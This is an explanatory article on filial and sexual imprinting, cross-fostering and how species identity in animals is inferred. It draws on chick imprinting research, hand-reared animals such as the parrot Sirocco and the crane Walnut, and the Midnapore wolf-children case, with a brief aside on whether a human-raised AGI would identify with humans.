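# Imprinting, cross-fostering and species identity in animals raised by another species

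## Attachment, mate choice and sense of kind, and how each is tested

Imprinting is learning by which a young animal comes to restrict its social preferences to something it met early in life, which in nature is usually a parent. When a person or an animal of another species takes the parent's place, the young animal can come to prefer that substitute instead, as did the goslings that followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Biologists distinguish two forms. In filial imprinting, shortly after hatching or birth, the young animal learns which object or individual to follow as its parent. Sexual imprinting happens later, around the onset of sexual maturity according to McCabe (2013) in *Imprinting*, and shapes which kind of animal it will prefer as a mate.

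Both forms have a sensitive period, a stage of development when experience most strongly affects later preferences. In *Imprinting and Attachment*, Bateson (2017) argues that maturation helps to start this period but experience ends it, rejecting the older idea of a window that opens and then shuts. The chick gets to know its mother, its siblings or merely the walls of its cage, learns to tell them from everything else, and from then on avoids strange things. Enforced contact with a stranger can wear down that avoidance until the bird forms a new preference. According to McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, thyroid hormones also play a critical part, though extra doses do not extend the period in domestic chicks beyond about ten days after hatching.

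### A parrot that "thinks he's human"

The kākāpō is a flightless, nocturnal parrot found only in New Zealand. One male, Sirocco, hatched there in 1997 and fell ill at three weeks old, after which conservation staff reared him by hand, the first male kākāpō to grow up that way. When they released him on his island he took more interest in people than in other kākāpō. The Department of Conservation's *Sirocco the kākāpō conservation superstar* calls him "the kākāpō who thinks he's human", and a zoo vet told the NZ Herald much the same, adding that Sirocco had grown up without other kākāpō. He sits on people's knees and follows them about their chores. He once followed a family of rangers off a jetty into the sea, when nobody there knew whether kākāpō could swim. (He paddled back.)

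Sirocco also courts people. A male kākāpō ready to mate digs a bowl in the ground, inflates himself and booms all night to attract females. Sirocco does this near humans, then climbs their legs and tries to mate with their heads. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Seduced By a Rare Parrot*, he did this so often that scientists made a dimpled rubber helmet to collect his semen, but it never worked.

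Yet he still sounds mostly like a kākāpō. Bell, Carpenter, Dewhurst and colleagues (2013), in *Unusual vocalisations from a male kakapo*, recorded him over several nights in May 2012 and heard the harsh "skraark" that males of the species use in territorial disputes. They also heard quiet, wordless "mutterings", mostly below 2 kHz, that sounded like a human voice in the next room and that nobody had reported from any other kākāpō. He muttered around people, and more persistently when someone stroked him. Bell and colleagues think he may have picked up the sounds as a chick from voices in a nearby hut, but they leave the question open because nobody has properly studied kākāpō calls.

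What would it mean for the zoo vet to be right? The phrase runs together at least four things.

Attachment is a bond with a particular individual, which an animal shows by seeking that individual under stress and exploring more when it is near. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who helped found the study of attachment in children, adopted a strict criterion for it: the baby does not treat the attachment figure as interchangeable with anyone else. Babies have only a few such figures, and many friendly relationships do not qualify (Ainsworth, 1979, *Infant—Mother Attachment*). Social preference is looser and means choosing to spend time with one kind of animal over another. Mate preference is choosing to court or mate with one kind over another. Self-classification is placing oneself in a category such as human or kākāpō, and it is the only one of the four that matches what the vet literally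 said.

Sirocco prefers people both as social companions and as mates. It is unclear whether he is attached to any particular person, since he seems to follow whoever is nearby. There is no evidence of how he classifies himself. He courts people the way a kākāpō courts other kākāpō, and a bird can be attracted to people without having any view about what it is. Laboratory chicks will imprint on a rotating red box, but nobody infers from this that they classify themselves as boxes.

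*The strange story of the white-naped crane that fell in love* (Dingfelder, 2018) describes Walnut, a white-naped crane at a Smithsonian breeding centre in Virginia. She bows to one man, her keeper Chris Crowe, raises her wings to him and trumpets the opening of her species' duet, while ignoring the male crane who calls to her from a nearby yard. Unlike Sirocco, apparently, she has fixed on one individual, but her call, like his "skraark", belongs to her own species. Biologists sometimes describe such a pattern as an animal's "species identity", meaning that it treats itself as a member of some species. They can only infer this from behaviour, and the four kinds of behaviour may point to different species.

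This distinction also matters for artificial intelligence. Some people hope that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would count itself as one of us if humans raised it, and people have argued about this since 2008. The hope is closest to a claim about self-classification, for which there is the least evidence from animals.

### Approach and the preference score

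The usual test of filial imprinting is a choice between two objects. An experimenter exposes a chick to one of them, say an illuminated rotating red box, and later offers it that box and a blue cylinder it has never seen. The preference score is the share of the chick's approach that goes to the familiar object:

$$\text{preference score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{approach to familiar object}}{\text{approach to familiar object} + \text{approach to new object}}$$

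A chick that makes 80 units of approach to the familiar box and 20 to the new cylinder scores 100 × 80 / (80 + 20) = 80. A chick with no preference scores 50, one that runs only towards the familiar object scores 100, and one that runs only towards the new object scores 0. Approach can mean distance run in a wheel, as in *Neuronal Plasticity and Multisensory Integration in Filial Imprinting*, or seconds spent near a screen, as in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. Some laboratories don't multiply by 100, so they would report the first chick's score as 0.8.

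In one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks spent two hours with a red box and then either rested in the dark for six hours or had their sleep broken. The rested chicks had a mean imprinting score of 84.8. The disturbed chicks averaged 56.2, which the researchers could not distinguish from no imprinting, even though these chicks got six hours of rest afterwards.

The score does not measure how far a chick ran. A chick that runs equally to the two objects scores 50, as does one that sits still, and a chick that runs 80 units towards one object and 20 towards the other scores the same as one that runs 8 and 2. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* therefore also analysed the total distance run, and balanced which side each object stood on. Chicks can also favour one object before any training, so the starting score is not always 50. Careful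 experimenters match the two objects for attractiveness or train each chick on the one it likes less. When researchers trained chicks on the less-liked object, the mean score rose from 39.8 to 73.0.

A chick that has learned well can also score low. After a short exposure, chicks temporarily prefer something slightly new, which perhaps helps them learn what their mother looks like from behind. Sex also matters. *Response of male and female domestic chicks to change in the number* cites earlier work in which females spent more time near familiar companions and males near unfamiliar ones.

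The score's largest gap as a measure of species identity is that it does not separate preference for an individual from preference for its kind. After 200 minutes with a stuffed jungle fowl, chicks can tell it from another stuffed fowl with similar plumage. A hand-reared bird that approaches its keeper rather than an unfamiliar bird may therefore prefer humans in general or only that keeper. Testing it with an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar bird can separate the two.

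### The Strange Situation

A test of attachment to an individual must include that individual leaving. Ainsworth developed such a test, the Strange Situation, for one-year-old children. It takes a little over 20 minutes, and its eight episodes are as follows, according to the University of Utah's *The Episode of the Strange Situation*.

| Episode | Present | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
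| 1 | Mother, baby, observer | 30 seconds | Observer shows them the room and leaves |
| 2 | Mother, baby | 3 minutes | Baby explores; mother takes no part unless play needs prompting |
| 3 | Stranger, mother, baby | 3 minutes | Stranger sits silent, then talks to mother, then approaches baby; mother slips out |
| 4 | Stranger, baby | 3 minutes or less | First separation |
| 5 | Mother, baby | 3 minutes or more | First reunion; mother comforts baby, then says goodbye and goes |
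| 6 | Baby | 3 minutes or less | Second separation |
| 7 | Stranger, baby | 3 minutes or less | Stranger returns and responds to baby |
| 8 | Mother, baby | 3 minutes | Second reunion; mother picks baby up, stranger leaves |

The experimenter ends a separation early if the baby becomes too upset. The stranger is there to show whether the baby is attached to its mother in particular or would settle as readily with any friendly adult.

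A baby that uses its mother as what Ainsworth called a secure base explores while she is present. When she leaves, it explores less and is likely to become distressed, and when she returns, it seeks her out and then goes back to playing. Coders give most weight to the reunions, above all to how the baby greets its mother and how long it takes to return to the toys (van Rosmalen, van der Veer and van der Horst, 2015, *Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure*). They sort babies into secure, avoidant, ambivalent and disorganised groups. Avoidant babies rarely cry when the mother leaves and ignore or avoid her when she comes back, but Ainsworth still counted them as attached, though anxiously. Similarly, an animal that ignores its keeper's return in this test is not necessarily indifferent to the keeper.

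Researchers have not consistently confirmed the strong claims that a child's attachment pattern lasts or that it shapes later development. Ainsworth regretted that colleagues used the test as a shortcut without watching the child at home. Other researchers have since adapted it for dogs and their owners.

### Courtship and mirrors

A mate-choice test looks much like the chick's choice between two objects. In *Quality of public information matters in mate-choice copying in female zebra finches*, a female could perch near either of two males, and the experimenters swapped the males' cages after 20 minutes so that a preference for one side would cancel out. A test of a cross-fostered bird would offer it a choice between a member of its own species and a member of the foster species.

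Time spent nearby is weak evidence of sexual interest, however. *Mate Choice in Adult Female Bengalese Finches* cautions that a female who hops onto a perch to hear a song may simply know the song. Better studies count behaviour specific to mating. A courting male Bengalese finch faces the female, pivots from side to side, fluffs his feathers and sings in a way that observers can easily distinguish from his other singing. For females, researchers count the display that invites copulation. In *Auditory and sexual preferences for a father's song can co-emerge*, females given the hormone estradiol to bring out this display performed it more in response to their father's song than to unfamiliar songs. By this standard, Sirocco's booming and Walnut's bows are good evidence of mate preference, and better evidence than following.

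Self-classification has no comparable test. One candidate is a sorting task in which the experimenter teaches an animal to put pictures of people in one pile and pictures of animals in another, then hands it a picture of itself. Apes raised in human homes are the natural subjects. Even a clear result is hard to interpret, because an ape that puts its own picture with the people may be sorting familiar faces from unfamiliar ones.

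The other candidate is the mirror test. Mississippi State University's *Viki Uses Mirror* describes the standard version, in which an experimenter lets chimpanzees get used to mirrors, anaesthetises them and paints a red dot on each forehead. When they wake, they take no notice of the dot until they see their reflection, and then they touch their own foreheads. The university credits Donald Griffin with the test, but the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised it. A chimpanzee that passes has connected the reflection with its own body. This does not show that it has a category for that body, since it could pass while counting itself as a chimpanzee, a human or nothing in particular.

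### What cross-fostering separates

Parents normally supply both genes and upbringing, so a young animal could resemble its parents because of either. Cross-fostering separates these influences by having parents of another species, or humans (hand-rearing), raise the young animal. The method also works between families or groups of one species. *The Double Pedigree* describes a design in which experimenters move half of each brood to the other group and leave the rest at home, so that siblings share genes but differ in upbringing. Rearing is responsible if the moved young behave like their foster family, and genes are responsible if they still behave like the siblings they left.

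Even one animal can sometimes provide suggestive evidence. Keith and Cathy Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, like a human child. Mississippi State University's *The food bark* describes a film of her giving a chimpanzee call that she had presumably never heard from the Hayeses.

Cross-fostering cannot separate the effects of an animal's genes from those of its experiences before the move. These experiences can matter even in the egg, because an unhatched bird's own calls strengthen its later preference for the maternal call. Moving a newborn may itself change its development, a warning that *Within-Family Environment and Cross-Fostering Stress Affect Behavior and Physiology in Wild Cavies* repeats from work on mice and rats.

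A more serious difficulty for questions about species identity is that cross-fostering both adds the company of another species and removes the company of the animal's own. Sirocco grew up with people and without other kākāpō. He may have learned to want people, or he may never have learned to want kākāpō and settled for the company available. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs further groups of young, some raised with both species and some with neither.

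### What can mislead

Rearing without companions is thus the first confound to look for, and it is present in most of the famous cases. The second is fear of the unfamiliar. Bateson argues that the sensitive period ends when the young bird starts to avoid what it does not know. If so, a hand-reared bird that moves away from a member of its own species and towards a person could be drawn to the person or frightened of the other bird, and the preference score would be the same. Offering the unfamiliar bird against an empty compartment would help to show which. Bateson also warns that laboratory conditions, such as a running wheel and a red box, are impoverished. Chicks in the wild spend most of their first day under the hen and seem hardly to notice her.

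The presence of people can also affect a test, because a hand-reared animal treats them as company. When Dingfelder watched Walnut through binoculars from behind a van, the crane ignored Crowe's advances. Almost as soon as Dingfelder got into the van, Walnut began to bow. An observer who had stayed outside would have recorded that Walnut did not respond to Crowe.

Sample sizes are often tiny. Sirocco is a single case, and one animal cannot show how much of its behaviour comes from upbringing and how much from temperament. Crowe also courted two other difficult female cranes. One eventually paired with a male crane, and the other seems able to bond with both cranes and humans. Even chicks trained the same way vary a lot. In the running-wheel experiment on multisensory imprinting, the researchers trained 30 chicks and kept only the eight that scored above 70 for the next stage.

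The evidence that Walnut imprinted on a human is anecdotal. Her keepers inferred it from her behaviour as an adult, more than 20 years after she hatched, and no record of her first weeks exists to check it against. She hatched in 1981 at the International Crane Foundation in Wisconsin, where volunteers raised the chicks in small groups so that they would see other cranes. George Archibald, the foundation's co-founder, supposes that she was one of the aggressive chicks that had to live apart, and that "somebody paid too much attention to her". But he does not remember her, and neither does any keeper she had before Crowe. The story that she had killed two male cranes is also a rumour, though the staff in Virginia believe it.

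## Birds that follow the first thing they see, since 1873

Nobody recorded Walnut's first weeks, but researchers have watched newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings hour by hour. Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues report in *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting* that Thomas More wrote about the following behaviour of incubator chickens in *Utopia* in 1516. Douglas Spalding, a self-taught British naturalist, brought the behaviour into the scientific literature in 1873. He had set out to refute psychologists who thought that a chick must learn to judge distance by eye.

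### Spalding's hooded chicks

Spalding's *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873, reprinted 1902) describes experiments on chicks that were just starting to break out of their eggs. Before they opened their eyes, Spalding put small elastic-necked hoods on them, and he kept them hooded for one to three days. He then unhooded each chick on a table covered with white paper, with a few insects on it, and noted the time of every movement. Within two to fifteen minutes, the twenty chicks he tested were pecking at insects and specks, and they never missed by more than a hair's breadth.

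Spalding's chicks recognised a hen's call the first time they heard it. Nine that had hatched in a dark flannel bag ran over rough ground towards a box where a hen was calling. They showed no such preference by sight, and would follow a hen, a duck or a person equally readily. Day-old chicks ran after Spalding, and older ones followed him for miles and came to his whistle. They did this because he had let them follow him from the start, though onlookers thought he had some occult power over them.

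Timing seemed to matter. When Spalding tried to return one ten-day-old chick to its mother, the hen followed it and tried to entice it, but it kept running to the house or to any person it saw, even after dozens of blows with a small branch. He put it under the hen at night, and it left her in the morning. He regretted that his notes on this point were thin. He kept three other chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, and when he took the hoods off, they fled from him and beat against the window like wild birds. He wrote that they would have run to him if he had unhooded them a day earlier, and he concluded that the change came from within the chicks and not from experience.

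He also put a newly hatched chick with an eleven-day-old turkey that he had reared. Both followed him for several weeks, and when he left them they kept each other company all summer and ignored the other poultry. Like Sirocco, though, the chick kept the habits of its own species. It watched the turkey stalk flies for months but never took up the method.

### What Lorenz claimed

In 1911 the Berlin zoologist Oskar Heinroth described incubator-hatched greylag goslings that treated people as their parents. When he put such a gosling with a family of geese, it ran back to the nearest human. Konrad Lorenz, who learned from Heinroth, built a theory on such cases in a 1935 paper about the "companion" in the bird's world. His goslings attached themselves to whichever they met first, a goose or Lorenz. He named the process "imprinting", although others had seen it before him (Benes, in *Konrad Lorenz,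 1903–1989*).

Lorenz thought that imprinting differed from ordinary learning because it needed no food or other reward, could happen only in a brief critical period soon after hatching, and could not be reversed. He thought the young bird learned the features of a species rather than of one individual, so a gosling that imprinted on him would follow people in general. In his view, the same early learning settled which species the bird would court as an adult. Spalding's ten-day-old chick behaved as this theory would lead one to expect when it ran to any person it saw and would not go back to the hen.

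In Lorenz's original theory, how far being raised by humans could change a bird depended on its species. According to Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, Lorenz noted that newly hatched greylag goslings could be induced to follow their human keeper, but newly hatched curlews could not. He supposed that curlews have an innate picture of their proper companion, while geese have to get one from experience.

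Of these claims, the one about courtship has the most separate literature, made up of experiments on mate choice. The rest of the theory was about following, which psychologists could test in a laboratory.

### Hess's ducklings

In the 1950s the American psychologist Eckhard Hess and his colleague A. O. Ramsay built a machine for imprinting ducklings. In an early version, ducklings could follow a decoy along a 12-foot runway in a dark room. One decoy contained a heater and wore a felt apron that a duckling could creep under for warmth. Monitor on Psychology (2011) describes a motorised arm that moved a papier-mâché duck around the runway while it played a recorded duck call or a human imitation of one. Levers in the floor counted the duckling's steps, and afterwards a trap door returned the duckling to its box.

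The machine made it possible to vary the duckling's age and the object while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Ducklings also followed coloured spheres, and they imprinted more strongly on blue spheres than on white ones. Hess and Ramsay tried playing sounds to eggs through speakers in the incubator or nest, without success. Their best-known finding was that ducklings imprinted best 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In Hess's 1959 account, which Bolhuis summarises, the percentage of positive responses to the object rose until about 15 hours and then fell, and by 30 hours it was almost zero. This looked like the critical period that Lorenz had described.

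Hess also proposed a "law of effort", which held that the harder a bird works to follow, the more strongly it imprints. Patrick Bateson and a colleague later found this correlation in chicks but judged it too weak to support a law.

The sharp peak has not held up well either. In 1970 Smith and Nott used an object that domestic chicks could both see and hear, and got them to begin following it as late as ten days after hatching. The chicks were still following on day 28. This shows that Hess's 30 hours was not a general limit, but not that he measured wrongly, since chicks differ from ducklings and an object that makes sound is more attractive than a silent one.

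Testing whether a 30-hour-old duckling can still imprint requires one that has not yet imprinted on anything, which is hard to ensure because a young bird can imprint even on the walls of its cage. An older duckling may therefore fail to follow the decoy because it already prefers its cage. Moltz and Stettner reported in 1961 that ducklings reared in diffuse light, without patterns to learn, stayed responsive for longer.

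This fits Bateson's view that the bird's own learning ends the sensitive period, which replaced the idea of a strict critical period. Bolhuis credits an early version of this view to Sluckin and Salzen (1961). Spalding's three chicks are hard to explain on this view, because they fled even though they had spent nearly four days under hoods with little or nothing to look at. Hoffman, an American psychologist who worked with ducklings, thought that fear of new things grows with age whether or not the bird has imprinted. Both accounts can be partly right. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, finds abundant evidence that imprinting can end the sensitive period, but does not rule out that development helps to end it.

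### Reversals, and what the first object leaves behind

If avoidance of new things closes the imprinting period, forcing a bird to live with a new object should reopen it. Salzen and Meyer tested this idea in 1967 and 1968. They hung a coloured ball in each chick's home cage for three days, and the chicks then preferred it to a ball of another colour. They then replaced it with the other ball, and after three more days the chicks preferred the new one.

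Bolhuis, following the psychologist Julian Jaynes, points out that "irreversible" can mean two things. It can mean that an imprinted bird will never direct its social behaviour towards anything else, which Salzen and Meyer's experiments with chicks refute. It can also mean that the bird never forgets the original object, even if it becomes attached to another. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better.

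Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment in 1981 and got the same reversal, but after three days in isolation the chicks preferred the first ball again. The chicks might, however, have forgotten both balls and reverted to an unlearned preference for one colour. Bolhuis and Bateson resolved this ambiguity in 1990. They gave chicks three days with one object, three days with another and then three days with both. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks shifted back towards the original until they showed no clear preference. When the objects differed in colour, shape and pattern, the chicks clearly preferred the original again, whichever of the two it had been.

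Bateson explained this with a model that has a recognition system with plenty of room and an executive system with little room, which controls what the bird does. When a chick gets to know an object, its memory of that object occupies part of the executive system, which other memories cannot then take over. Links that the chick does not use grow weaker, but use can restore them. A new object can therefore control a chick's behaviour for a time without erasing its memory of the old one. Bateson and Gabriel Horn, a Cambridge neuroscientist, turned the idea into a neural network in 1994. A connection in the network strengthens when both ends are active together and weakens when only the receiving end is active. The network develops a sensitive period, which ends as a result of its own learning. Bateson and Horn made strengthening four times as powerful as weakening. An estimate from the behaviour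 of real chicks gave a ratio of 4.3 to 1, though McCabe cautions that the estimate assumes the model is physiologically right.

Chicks with the same preference score can also differ in how easily a new companion would change their preference, depending on how long they spent with the original object. McCabe's 2026 review describes chicks trained for either 15 or 60 minutes with a red box or a blue cylinder. A day later, the two groups had similar scores. When chicks spent time with the other object between training and testing, their preference for the original fell, but it fell less in those trained for 60 minutes.

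### Why a stuffed hen is harder to replace than a box

In 1985 Boakes and Panter reported an apparent exception to the finding that imprinting can be reversed. Some chicks spent their first two days with a live hen and others with a moving toy windmill. Both groups then spent three days with a moving cup. The windmill chicks imprinted on the cup, but the hen chicks did not. This suggested that imprinting might be irreversible if the first object was a live hen.

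In 1988, Bolhuis and Trooster tested whether chicks' imprinted preferences could be reversed, using a rotating red box and a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken. They matched the two for attractiveness, exposed day-old chicks to one, tested their preference, and exposed them to the other the next day. Chicks that started with the box changed their preference after seeing the fowl, but chicks that started with the fowl largely kept theirs after seeing the box. This happened even when the chicks that started with the box had the higher initial preference score, so a stronger initial preference cannot explain it. They proposed that a chick prefers the stuffed fowl both because it has learned that particular object and because it has an unlearned preference for things with a head and neck, while its preference for the box depends on learning alone.

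Their account predicts that a chick should be able to switch its preference from one hen to another, since both have heads, and Kent found in 1987 that chicks can. After three days with a live hen, chicks preferred her to an unfamiliar one, but after three days with a second hen they preferred the second. They also lost their preference after four hours away from the familiar hen. These results count against Lorenz's claim that birds imprint on a species, not an individual, since Kent's chicks could tell one hen from another.

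Hindman's 1981 experiment is the closest of these to cross-fostering. Chicks lived for three weeks with either another chick or a guinea pig, then switched companions. The switch affected their preferences but did not reverse them. Bolhuis suggests that three weeks was long enough to make the original preference resistant to change. Guinea pigs also have heads, so the predisposition may have helped keep the chicks attached to them, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of time.

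None of these experiments used a human foster parent, so it is unclear where one would fall on this scale. A person has a head, a neck and a face, and might be as hard to replace as a hen. Only 17 of the 93 filial studies in Chamberlain and colleagues' sample used a live animal, and the rest relied on artificial objects. Bateson notes that researchers have also concentrated on species that are feathered and active early in life.

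### The part of the brain that holds the memory

Researchers first noticed the predisposition because it remained after brain damage. In 1979 Horn, McCabe and Bateson looked for the part of a chick's brain that changes during imprinting. They used a radioactive ingredient of RNA to see where the forebrain was making more RNA. The increase stood out in one region, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM, called the IMHV in older papers), and depended on how much the chick had learned.

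Several kinds of experiment suggest that the IMM stores what chicks learn. Chicks do not imprint if surgeons remove it from both sides of the brain before training, and McCabe's 2026 review reports no sign that these removals affected other behaviour. Blocking the IMM's NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, also prevents imprinting. McCabe, Horn and Bateson passed electrical pulses into the IMM for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second, and the chicks later approached a light flashing at the same rate. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

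The left and right IMM do different jobs. When researchers removed the right IMM soon after training, the chick depended on the left one to recognise the object a day later. When they removed the left one instead, the right one had time to help set up a memory elsewhere, and the chick could then recognise the object without any IMM. Researchers call this other place S′ and have suggested several locations for it, but they still do not know where it is.

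In 1984 Horn and McCabe compared the results of their lesion experiments. Removing the IMM abolished the preference of chicks trained on a box or a cylinder, but only partly affected chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl. Something outside the IMM was drawing chicks to the fowl, whether or not they had seen one before.

Mark Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn followed this up in 1985. They exposed day-old chicks to the stuffed fowl, the red box or only white light, and tested them 2 or 24 hours later. All three groups, including the chicks trained on the box, liked the fowl more at 24 hours than at 2 hours. The effect of training, measured as the gap between each trained group and the light-only group, stayed the same. The trained chicks had learned to favour the object they had seen, while the predisposition separately drew all the chicks towards the fowl.

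Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the fowl attracted the chicks. They offered an intact fowl alongside altered versions, ranging from a model with its wings, head and legs in the wrong places to a box covered with scraps of jungle fowl skin. The chicks preferred the intact bird only when the alternative had no recognisable jungle fowl features left. A head and neck alone attracted them as strongly as the whole bird, as did a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator of chickens.

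The predisposition therefore draws a chick to something with a face, usually its mother in a farmyard or a forest, without identifying the chick's own species. Through imprinting, the chick then learns what that particular animal looks like. This learning requires the IMM, because chicks that lost it before training cannot tell the stuffed fowl they trained with from a similar one. If the animal is a duck or a person, the chick cannot recognise it as the wrong species through this system, although the hen's call might help, since Spalding's chicks recognised it without having heard it before.

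Chicks develop the predisposition after hatching, and only if they get some mild stimulation. Those that sit quietly in a dark incubator do not develop it. An hour or two in a running wheel in the dark is enough if it comes roughly 20 to 40 hours after hatching. (McCabe's 2019 review puts the start of this window at about 10 hours.) The preference appears about a day later. It does not block other learning, because chicks that already prefer the fowl can still imprint on a red box.

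### The work in Trento

Giorgio Vallortigara's group at the University of Trento in Italy has since studied what else attracts inexperienced chicks. The group traced the attraction of the head to the arrangement of facial features. It also found that chicks with no visual experience prefer the movement of living things to other movement. Objects that start moving by themselves, or change speed without an outside cause, attract them too. McCabe notes that these cues capture a chick's attention, but that researchers have yet to establish how far they lead to a filial bond and how far to pecking at prey.

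Lemaire (2021), in *Filial imprinting and social predispositions in chicks (Gallus gallus domesticus)*, used an automated set-up that could follow chicks for days, whereas most earlier work had covered the first few hours. Three days with an artificial object produced robust and lasting preferences. After less exposure, the chicks' predispositions strongly influenced their preferences. This fits Bolhuis and Trooster's result. The longer an unsuitable parent raises a chick, the less the chick's predispositions can draw it elsewhere. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive periods for social development*, describe predispositions and imprinting as influencing each other, so that in nature chicks imprint on a suitable companion.

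Birds can also learn more than the look of one object. In 2016 Martinho and Kacelnik at Oxford let ducklings follow a pair of objects, either alike or different in shape, for about half an hour. The ducklings then chose between two pairs of objects they had never seen, one matching and one not. Those that had followed a matching pair tended to follow the new matching pair, and other ducklings did the same with colour. So a duckling can learn a relation, which is more abstract than anything Lorenz had in mind. The experiment tested only what ducklings prefer to follow, so it doesn't show how a duckling sees itself.

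### Thyroid hormone and the ten-day limit

Thyroid hormone affects the sensitive period for imprinting. The thyroid gland releases a hormone, T4, which the enzyme Dio2 converts to a more active form, T3. The amount of T3 in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and rises again when the chick imprints. When Yamaguchi and colleagues blocked the enzyme, either throughout the body or only in the IMM, chicks did not imprint. Injecting T3 made imprinting more effective and extended the sensitive period by several days. Both T3 and having already imprinted on one object made it easier for a chick to imprint on a second.

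That last result is surprising if imprinting is what closes the sensitive period. One way to reconcile the two, in line with McCabe's 2019 review, is to separate the ability to learn from the willingness to approach. An imprinted chick avoids new things, so its sensitive period looks closed, but it may still be able to learn a new companion if someone makes it stay near one. Horn similarly proposed that the chick can still form a memory of a new object, but that the link from that memory to the system that controls approach has changed.

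The predisposition also depends on T3. Lemaire found that blocking the hormone closed the sensitive period for chicks' preference for lifelike movement, and that injecting it reopened the period. Other chemicals can shift the timing. Chicks given a ketamine-based anaesthetic on the day they hatched could still imprint on a model jungle fowl eight days later, while chicks given only salt water could not. Because the model was a fowl, the drug may have acted partly on the predisposition.

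The period cannot be extended indefinitely. Extra doses have a ten-day limit in chicks, from which McCabe concludes in a 2026 review that something besides the hormone also controls the period. It is not known what that is, or whether other birds have a similar limit. The limit applies to forming a filial preference, not to keeping one. According to the same review, a preference formed in the first days can, with enough exposure, influence behaviour at least until the onset of adulthood.

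## Children said to have been raised by animals, since 1920

No scientist would separate a newborn child from people to see what it became attached to, as Spalding and his successors did with chicks, but there are many reports of children raised by animals. *Feral Man and Extreme Cases of Isolation* (Zingg, 1940) listed about thirty children who had supposedly grown up wild or cut off from people, some of them in the care of wolves, bears or pigs. Robert Zingg, an anthropologist at the University of Denver, thought the best attested case was that of two Indian girls, Amala and Kamala, which he called "a crucial experiment made by a mother-wolf". If he was right, the girls were human counterparts of Lorenz's goslings, and either might have come to treat herself as a wolf.

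### The diary

Joseph Singh was an Anglican missionary who ran an orphanage with his wife Rachel in Midnapore, west of Calcutta. In 1920, according to his diary, villagers told him about ghosts that lived in a hole under an ant hill. He had the hole dug out and found a wolf den. In Risan's retelling (*Wolves, humans and a new moral order of life*, 2025), two adult wolves ran off and the party killed a third. Inside, two girls and some wolf cubs were clinging together. Singh estimated that the younger girl, Amala, was about eighteen months old and the elder, Kamala, about eight years old.

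New Learning Online's *The Wolf Children of Godamuri* reprints extracts in which Singh describes the children's behavior. They went on all fours, with sores on their knees and palms, and ran so fast that they were hard to catch. They ate raw meat and carrion and lowered their mouths to the plate like dogs. They slept on top of each other, prowled after midnight, and showed their teeth when the other orphans tried to play with them. Elsewhere Singh describes them howling at night. He also claimed that they could see in the dark when other people could not, and that years of chewing bones had changed how their jaws moved. A child living with wolves might learn to move like them but would not gain their night vision, so these claims should lower confidence in the rest of his account.

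Amala died in September 1921, and the Singhs worked with Kamala for eight more years. Rachel massaged her stiff joints in the mornings while toddlers sat beside her, and later used biscuits to coax her to stretch and stand. Kamala first walked on two legs in January 1926, though she still dropped to all fours to run. She knew about 50 words when she died in November 1929, aged about 17.

A few 1927 entries in Singh's *The Diary of the Wolf-Children of Midnapore* are the closest the record comes to evidence about species identity. In July, Singh noted that the dogs had barked at Kamala during their meal for the first time, as they did at the other children. In August she threw five puppies off her lap, although she used to be fond of them. In December he wrote that she had "learned to identify herself with the children", based on an incident with biscuits. Rachel had given Kamala one early,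 and when the other children came running for theirs, Rachel scolded them and sent them out until the tea bell. Kamala put her biscuit on the table and left too. After the bell, when each child got two, she took one from Rachel and picked up the one she had left. Risan sees a sense of fairness in this, but Kamala might have been reacting to the scolding she had just heard.

There is better evidence that Kamala was attached to Rachel. When Singh fired a gun in May 1927 to distract the children from a quarrel, Kamala ran to the kitchen and tried to hide behind Rachel. Zingg adds that she missed Rachel greatly during a long absence. By the definition Ainsworth's work suggests, this looks like a bond with one person. Nothing in the diary shows what kind of creature Kamala thought she was.

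### Why psychologists believed it

The story reached the newspapers in October 1926, and some people doubted it at once. Papers Past's *In Wolves Lair* quotes the superintendent of the London Zoo, who thought the wolves would probably have eaten the children. Psychologists were more receptive. Kellogg (1931), in *Humanizing the Ape*, reports that John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, and others compared a newborn to virgin soil, which training could develop in any direction. On that view, a child raised by wolves should behave like a wolf, and Singh seemed to have found two such children. Such reports also helped prompt Winthrop Kellogg and his wife to raise a chimpanzee at home. Arnold Gesell of Yale, a leading authority on child development, wrote a book about Kamala.

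Zingg wrote that in every other story of a child raised by animals, the child had passed through several hands before it reached the person who described it. Singh said that he had seen the girls with the wolves himself, and he then watched Kamala for nine years.

In 1938 a group of American and British researchers met to discuss publishing Singh's diary. Zingg sent Singh their questions, and the answers appear in the book's footnotes and six forewords. Zingg delayed publication for almost three years while he and others tried to check the diary, and he reported that they had not disproved any of Singh's claims. It came out in 1942 in *Wolf-Children and Feral Man*, under both men's names.

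Checks on the reports were limited. Zingg admitted that he had been unable to reach scientists in India who could test them. A bishop vouched for Singh, and the English magistrate of Midnapore reviewed his material, but Zingg does not say that either man was at the den. Zingg also described the case of a South African "baboon boy", whose story a constable's hearsay had seemed to support. Zingg thought the evidence good enough to justify preliminary notes in the press, but further work in South Africa discredited the story.

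Zingg concluded from the Midnapore case that people are not born with what the sociologist Franklin Giddings had called "consciousness of kind", a creature's recognition of others as like itself. The girls had shunned humans almost as a wolf would and preferred any animal, even chickens. Kamala's affections moved to people only later.

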